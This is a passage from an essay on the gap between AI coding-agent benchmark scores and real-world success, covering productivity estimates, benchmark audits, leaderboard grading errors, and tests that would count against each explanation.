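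Studying records of ordinary work avoids the problem of asking people to give up AI. Epoch AI had three models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's Codex repository would take an engineer without AI. By these estimates, core contributors did at least 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

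Anthropic reports that its staff now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Both analyses count only merged code, so they can't show how often agents failed.

A better field test would include many agents, each with a raw score, a repaired score and a success rate on real tasks. If the bug explanation is right, the repaired scores should be much closer to the real success rates than the raw scores are. The rankings needn't improve, because repairs can leave the order of the agents almost unchanged, as Buchanan and colleagues found for Terminal-Bench.

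### Audit trails and a second score

One proposal is to publish audit results, leakage checks and a second score on the cleaner tasks. Ganhotra sums it up as "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would also include what reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests require, and how much uncertainty remains.

This would help outsiders estimate S − S\*. OpenAI published the overall results of its SWE-bench audits but, according to Ganhotra, not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can calculate a score on only the tasks it judged sound.

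A second score is easy to misread, however, because the cleaner tasks may also be easier. The scores that Wang and colleagues recalculated without the flagged tasks have the same problem. Repairing the flagged tasks is better than dropping them. If repair is impractical, maintainers could compare them with sound tasks that take a skilled person the same amount of time. Publishing the tests' unstated requirements is also risky because future models can learn them. Maintainers should add the requirements to the instructions at the same time and rerun the agents.

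An audit trail that covers only tasks would not have revealed the errors on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Besides the ungraded runs, Liu found that the leaderboard reported double the actual cost for 70 of 134 runs, and that 68% of its airline records listed the grader's actions as the agent's. Liu therefore wants leaderboards to report what share of runs they graded, label who performed each recorded action, and publish the changed results whenever the grader changes. Terminal-Bench already uses version numbers that show when a change requires new runs.

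Liu could detect these errors using only the leaderboard's published records. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings, but as of early November they had not changed the numbers.

Ganhotra's proposal is worth adopting, but it can't measure S\* − R because both of its scores come from the benchmark. Measuring that difference would require a third figure, such as the share of randomly sampled real tasks on which users accepted the agent's work.

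### Results that would count against each explanation

Two independent audits can test the excuse that undiscovered faults explain a remaining gap, because their overlap suggests how many faults both have missed.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides a rough example. The maintainers' repairs addressed 21 separate problems, and the auditing model used by Wang and colleagues found 14 of them, or two thirds. A hand check confirmed eight of the model's other findings, for a total of 22. If those 22 are also two thirds of all the problems, there are

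22 / (2/3) = 33

problems in the benchmark, four more than the 29 that at least one audit found. The true number is probably higher, since auditors tend to notice the same obvious faults and people checked only some of the model's other findings.

The bug explanation would be much less plausible if independent audits of both passing and failing runs left few faults undiscovered, and agents still completed far fewer comparable real tasks than we would expect from their repaired scores. It would also be less plausible if repeated repairs failed to shrink the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real tasks. A single bad result on real tasks wouldn't be enough evidence against it, because the sample might be small or the tasks unusually hard.

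Critics of benchmarks can also avoid being proved wrong by choosing a criterion that the benchmark never claimed to predict, such as success in an engineer's whole job. Both sides therefore need to agree in advance which real tasks count and who judges the results. The measurement explanation would fail for a benchmark if agents' repaired scores then matched their real success rates within a few points, including on vaguely worded requests and when reviewers apply standards that no test checks. If the scores matched only for clearly specified tasks, the benchmark would be a sound measure of that narrower kind of work, but the measurement explanation would still apply to anyone who used its scores to predict success on other work.
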